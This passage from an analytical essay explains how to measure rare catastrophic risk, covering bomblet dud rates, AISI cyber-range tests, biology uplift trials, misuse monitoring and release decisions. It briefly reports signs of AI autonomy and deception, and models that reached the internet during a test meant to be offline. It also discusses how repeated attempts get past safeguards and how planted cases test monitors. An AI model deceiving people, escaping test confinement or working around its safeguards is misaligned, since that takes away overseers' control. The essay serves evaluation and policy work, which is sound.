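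It helps to ask each side what result would change its mind. Someone who cannot name one is probably arguing about values or the burden of proof, which more data will not settle.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a proportion *p* of bomblets fail, each independently of the others. The chance that one bomblet works is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row all work is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a bomblet with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

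(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, or about 300 trials for a rate of 1%.

If one bomblet fails, the tester needs a larger sample, because the 5% now has to cover the chance of one failure as well as none. In their report on the M85, King and colleagues give the exact number of bomblets required:

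| Rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 | 208 | 257 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

Israel Military Industries claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% for the M85. A test of 10,000 bomblets would support that claim only if it found at most one armed dud. The Norwegian army found nine armed duds among 9,408 bomblets at Hjerkinn. The 0.92% failure rate it measured with the smaller propellant charge is also weaker evidence of a true rate below 1% than it appears, because if the true rate had been exactly 1%, the army would still have had about a 30% chance of finding so few duds.

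King and colleagues describe a tester who, after finding a failure, keeps testing until the sample reaches the next size in the table. This makes the test easier to pass than it should be at 95% confidence. A bomblet that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing at 299 trials, but about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four stopping points in that row. A tester should fix the sample size in advance or use a stricter rule that allows for repeated attempts.

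The calculation also depends on the trials resembling real use. The Norwegian trial was easily large enough to rule out a 2% failure rate on flat gravel, yet failure rates in Lebanon were about ten times the test result. In 1999 Norwegian testers had planted spruce trees on the range to see whether vegetation mattered. They recorded no bomblets caught in the branches and concluded that vegetation did not matter, but olive trees in Lebanon caught many. Firing another thousand shells at the gravel would have given a more precise failure rate for gravel, but would not have shown the rate in Lebanon.

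### A year without a catastrophe

The same arithmetic applies to years. If the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is the same every year, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% a year would take 299 years without one. At the same confidence, one year without a catastrophe rules out only an annual chance above 95%, and ten such years rule out only a chance above about 26%.

Counting uses of AI models instead of years produces a more impressive safety record but provides no more information about the annual risk. A defender of the track record may object that people use AI models billions of times a year, and that each use is a trial. Three billion uses without a catastrophe would show that the rate is below about one in a billion uses. But at three billion uses a year, a rate of one in a billion would mean three catastrophes a year. Nearly all of the uses also come from people who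 are not trying to do serious harm.

A year with no catastrophe attributed to AI is still some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. After one such year, the probability they assign to the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 47%. If investigators would recognise AI's part in only half of these catastrophes, it should fall only to about 49%.

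Even this small change assumes that the risk stays the same, but criminals learn from one another, and a record for 2026 covers models that differ greatly in ability. In a British government test that November, two new OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while an older one failed every time.

Waiting cannot settle a dispute about rare catastrophic misuse. Probably no such catastrophe will occur for years, whether the risk is tiny or alarming, and only a catastrophe would quickly prove an optimist wrong. Researchers can make more progress by dividing the catastrophe into stages. Somebody has to want to cause it, get help from a model, do the technical work and overcome the victims' defences. Researchers can test several of these stages without waiting for an attack.

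### Capability tests

The best recent example of a capability test is the one in which the two OpenAI models succeeded. UK AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows systems.

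*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company did so only in April.

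Twelve successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed against this network at least 78% of the time. But every run was against the same network, so the figure doesn't extend to other companies. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the simulation was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and the institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords. A mistake in setting up the router also let the models pose as machines already inside the network. The test could also have understated the models' abilities, since a bigger budget or a human adviser might have improved their results.

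The institute had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states. This was the right way to find out what the models can do. The test is therefore strong evidence that a severe attack is possible, which is the first step of a worst-case argument, but it provides no evidence about the misuse rate.

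A separate test has to measure the safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice repeated failures and block the account, so a realistic test should let the attacker keep trying and let the provider respond.

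One success can refute the claim that a model is unable to do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence for that claim. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Three months later, UK AISI reported that the same model had broken into Zero Energy every time it finished a run. The targets were different and the router mistake may have helped, so both results could be right. Still, treating the September result as a limit on the model's abilities would have been overconfident.

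### Trials of help for novices

A capability test measures what a model can do, but marginal risk depends on how much more people can do with the model than without it. The most direct way to measure this difference, often called "uplift", is to give the model to some people at random and compare them with the rest.

The largest such trial in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and had no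 instructor. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with the internet but no AI (6.6%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

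The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists within two months, but poor evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and so few people did that the comparison was very imprecise. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. Researchers would need roughly 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

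Other biology trials have also found that AI helps less in laboratory work than in computer-based tasks. In 2025, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a simpler procedure, some with ChatGPT and some without, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly. In a 2026 trial that required only a computer, novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as those with the internet alone. METR (2026) makes a similar contrast, noting that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Cambridge trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

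One explanation is that novices lack the "tacit knowledge" that people learn by handling equipment. Participants in both groups of the Cambridge trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it showed them what to do. But bad advice also held them back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect instructions. Models from 2026 gave more accurate instructions. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect, but Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether novices do better in the laboratory with the newer models.

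People also disagree about which tasks matter. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If so, concern about the near-significant improvement in cell culture should outweigh reassurance from the lack of improvement in the whole process. On the other hand, the Cambridge researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. And a trial of novices cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at recognising bad advice and have less left to learn.

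These trials are slow. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. A government could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of tasks and a pool of volunteers ready, and repeating the trial with each major generation of models.

### Evidence from actual users

A staged release provides evidence about real users. Suppose that 1,000 vetted customers use a hosted model for three months and none of them seriously misuses it. If the provider would have noticed any misuse, the rule derived above implies that no more than about 0.3% of such customers are likely to misuse the model over a similar period. But 0.3% of 100 million users would be 300,000 people, and the public includes people the provider would not have approved. Each stage should therefore include more users than the last, and those users should be more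 like the general public.

A provider also needs to know how much misuse it misses. It can hire testers to pose as fraudsters or hackers without telling the people who monitor the system. If the testers plant 299 cases and the monitors catch them all, the provider can be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 1% of similar cases. Real criminals may be more inventive than the testers, but even a rough detection rate would make counts of banned accounts much easier to interpret.

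OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This policy could produce useful evidence if OpenAI reported how many users it had flagged, how many of them were harmless, and how often serious misuse came from someone it had not flagged.

Comparing harm before and after a restriction can show whether it worked, but only if researchers allow for other changes. Suppose fraud using one AI service falls from 1,000 cases a month to 600 after a new rule. If fraud using similar services without the rule falls from 1,000 to 800 over the same period, the rule probably prevented about 200 cases a month, not 400. If some of the fraudsters moved to the other services, the rule prevented even fewer. Researchers should therefore count the harm from all available tools, as economists did when they linked the reformulation of OxyContin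 to heroin deaths.

Such comparisons work best when the harms are common and the rules stay in place for a long time. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 could not have shown much about the rate of serious misuse, because the model had been public for only three days.

### Incident reporting

When reporting is voluntary, a company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Mandatory reporting reduces that problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them to regulators without undue delay. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

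These laws should make the record of serious incidents more complete, but no one can calculate how often incidents occur without knowing total use. A better rule would also require each company to report total use, how it looks for misuse, and the share of planted cases it catches. An independent body would need access to a sample of the logs to check the figures. The number of reported incidents would probably rise sharply in the first year as companies began reporting cases they had not previously disclosed.

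Reports should include near misses, because they are more common than disasters and can reveal a problem sooner. Some organisations already publish them voluntarily. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that a cyber test with internet access had produced the clearest real-world signs of autonomy and deception it had seen. The test had involved access to GitHub, a website for software developers, which the institute notified before publishing. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests at UK AISI, which had allowed internet access, and at Irregular, which had meant its test to be offline.

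Mandatory reporting works much less well for open-weight models. A developer cannot report misuse it never sees, so the duty would have to fall partly on the police, hospitals and companies that deal with the victims.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile when a decision is irreversible and better evidence may arrive soon, even if acting now looks beneficial on average. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop wild land that could not be restored later.

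Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is harmless and would bring $100 million of benefits, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would do $500 million of net damage. A six-month test would reveal which it is, but the delay would cost $10 million of the benefits. A hosted version would bring the same benefits, and if the model proved dangerous, the developer could withdraw it after $20 million of damage.

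| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $40 million |
| Test for six months, then publish only if harmless | $81 million |
| Wait six months, learn nothing, then publish | $31 million |
| Offer a hosted model now and withdraw it if dangerous | $88 million |

In this example, publishing now is better than never publishing, but testing first is worth about twice as much as publishing now. Testing first is better only because the developer learns from it, and a delay that taught it nothing would leave everyone worse off. The hosted release does best because the developer can learn from real use and still reverse its decision, although actual hosted models do not provide all the benefits of open ones.

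Opponents of delay reply that a temporary restriction can easily become permanent. Better evidence may always arrive next year, so officials can make the same argument indefinitely. If the test took three years instead of six months, the expected value of delay would fall to $36 million, and immediate publication would be the better choice. The restriction may also prevent the research that would justify lifting it, as Schedule I has done for some drugs.

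The reply is a good argument against an open-ended delay, but not against a short one with a plan for gathering evidence. A government that orders a delay should name the test, the people who will run it, and the date the restriction will expire unless the results justify renewing it. It should also check that other developers are not about to publish equally capable models.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

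The losing side in a dispute can usually find a fault in the test once the result is in. This is harder if both sides have already agreed on the test and what would follow from each result. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began. They later relaxed the standard for one task because it had proved impractical, but did so before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favour a particular result.

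A model reaches OpenAI's published threshold for "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It strengthened the safeguards before releasing the model, and UK AISI's later results supported a Critical rating. The threshold therefore prompted precautions before anyone had reported a disaster. Its weakness is that OpenAI sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and decides what to do next.

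For a public decision, a regulator should set the threshold after hearing from both sides, and an independent laboratory should run the test. The agreement should specify the sample size, how closely the conditions must match real use, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. That last provision assigns the burden of proof before either side knows whom it will favour. The agreement should also set a review date. Henry de Zoete, who runs UK AISI, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to "hold for a lot longer" than it did.

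The thresholds in the following table illustrate how specific an agreement should be, and the right numbers depend on how much harm is at stake. Someone who concedes an argument has to give up only that argument, and may still have another reason for the same conclusion.

| Argument | Observation that should make its holder yield | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, because safe use is possible | A representative survey finds too much harm in actual use, and no enforceable condition would prevent it | With 95% confidence, more than 1% of bomblets fail in places where armies have used them |
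| Permit, because observers have seen little harm | A new model can do serious harm that earlier ones could not, or monitors miss much of the misuse | The model breaks into a hardened, actively defended network in half its runs with its release safeguards on, or monitors catch fewer than 80% of 300 planted cases |
| Restrict, because severely harmful use is possible | Realistic trials find that the model adds little to what attackers can already do | With 95% confidence, the model makes success on the key tasks less than 1.2 times as likely, for both novices and trained biologists |
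| Restrict, because actual users do too much harm | A survey of current users finds little harm, or a controlled comparison finds that the restriction prevents little of it | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses cause serious harm, or the restriction reduces total harm from all tools by less than 10% |
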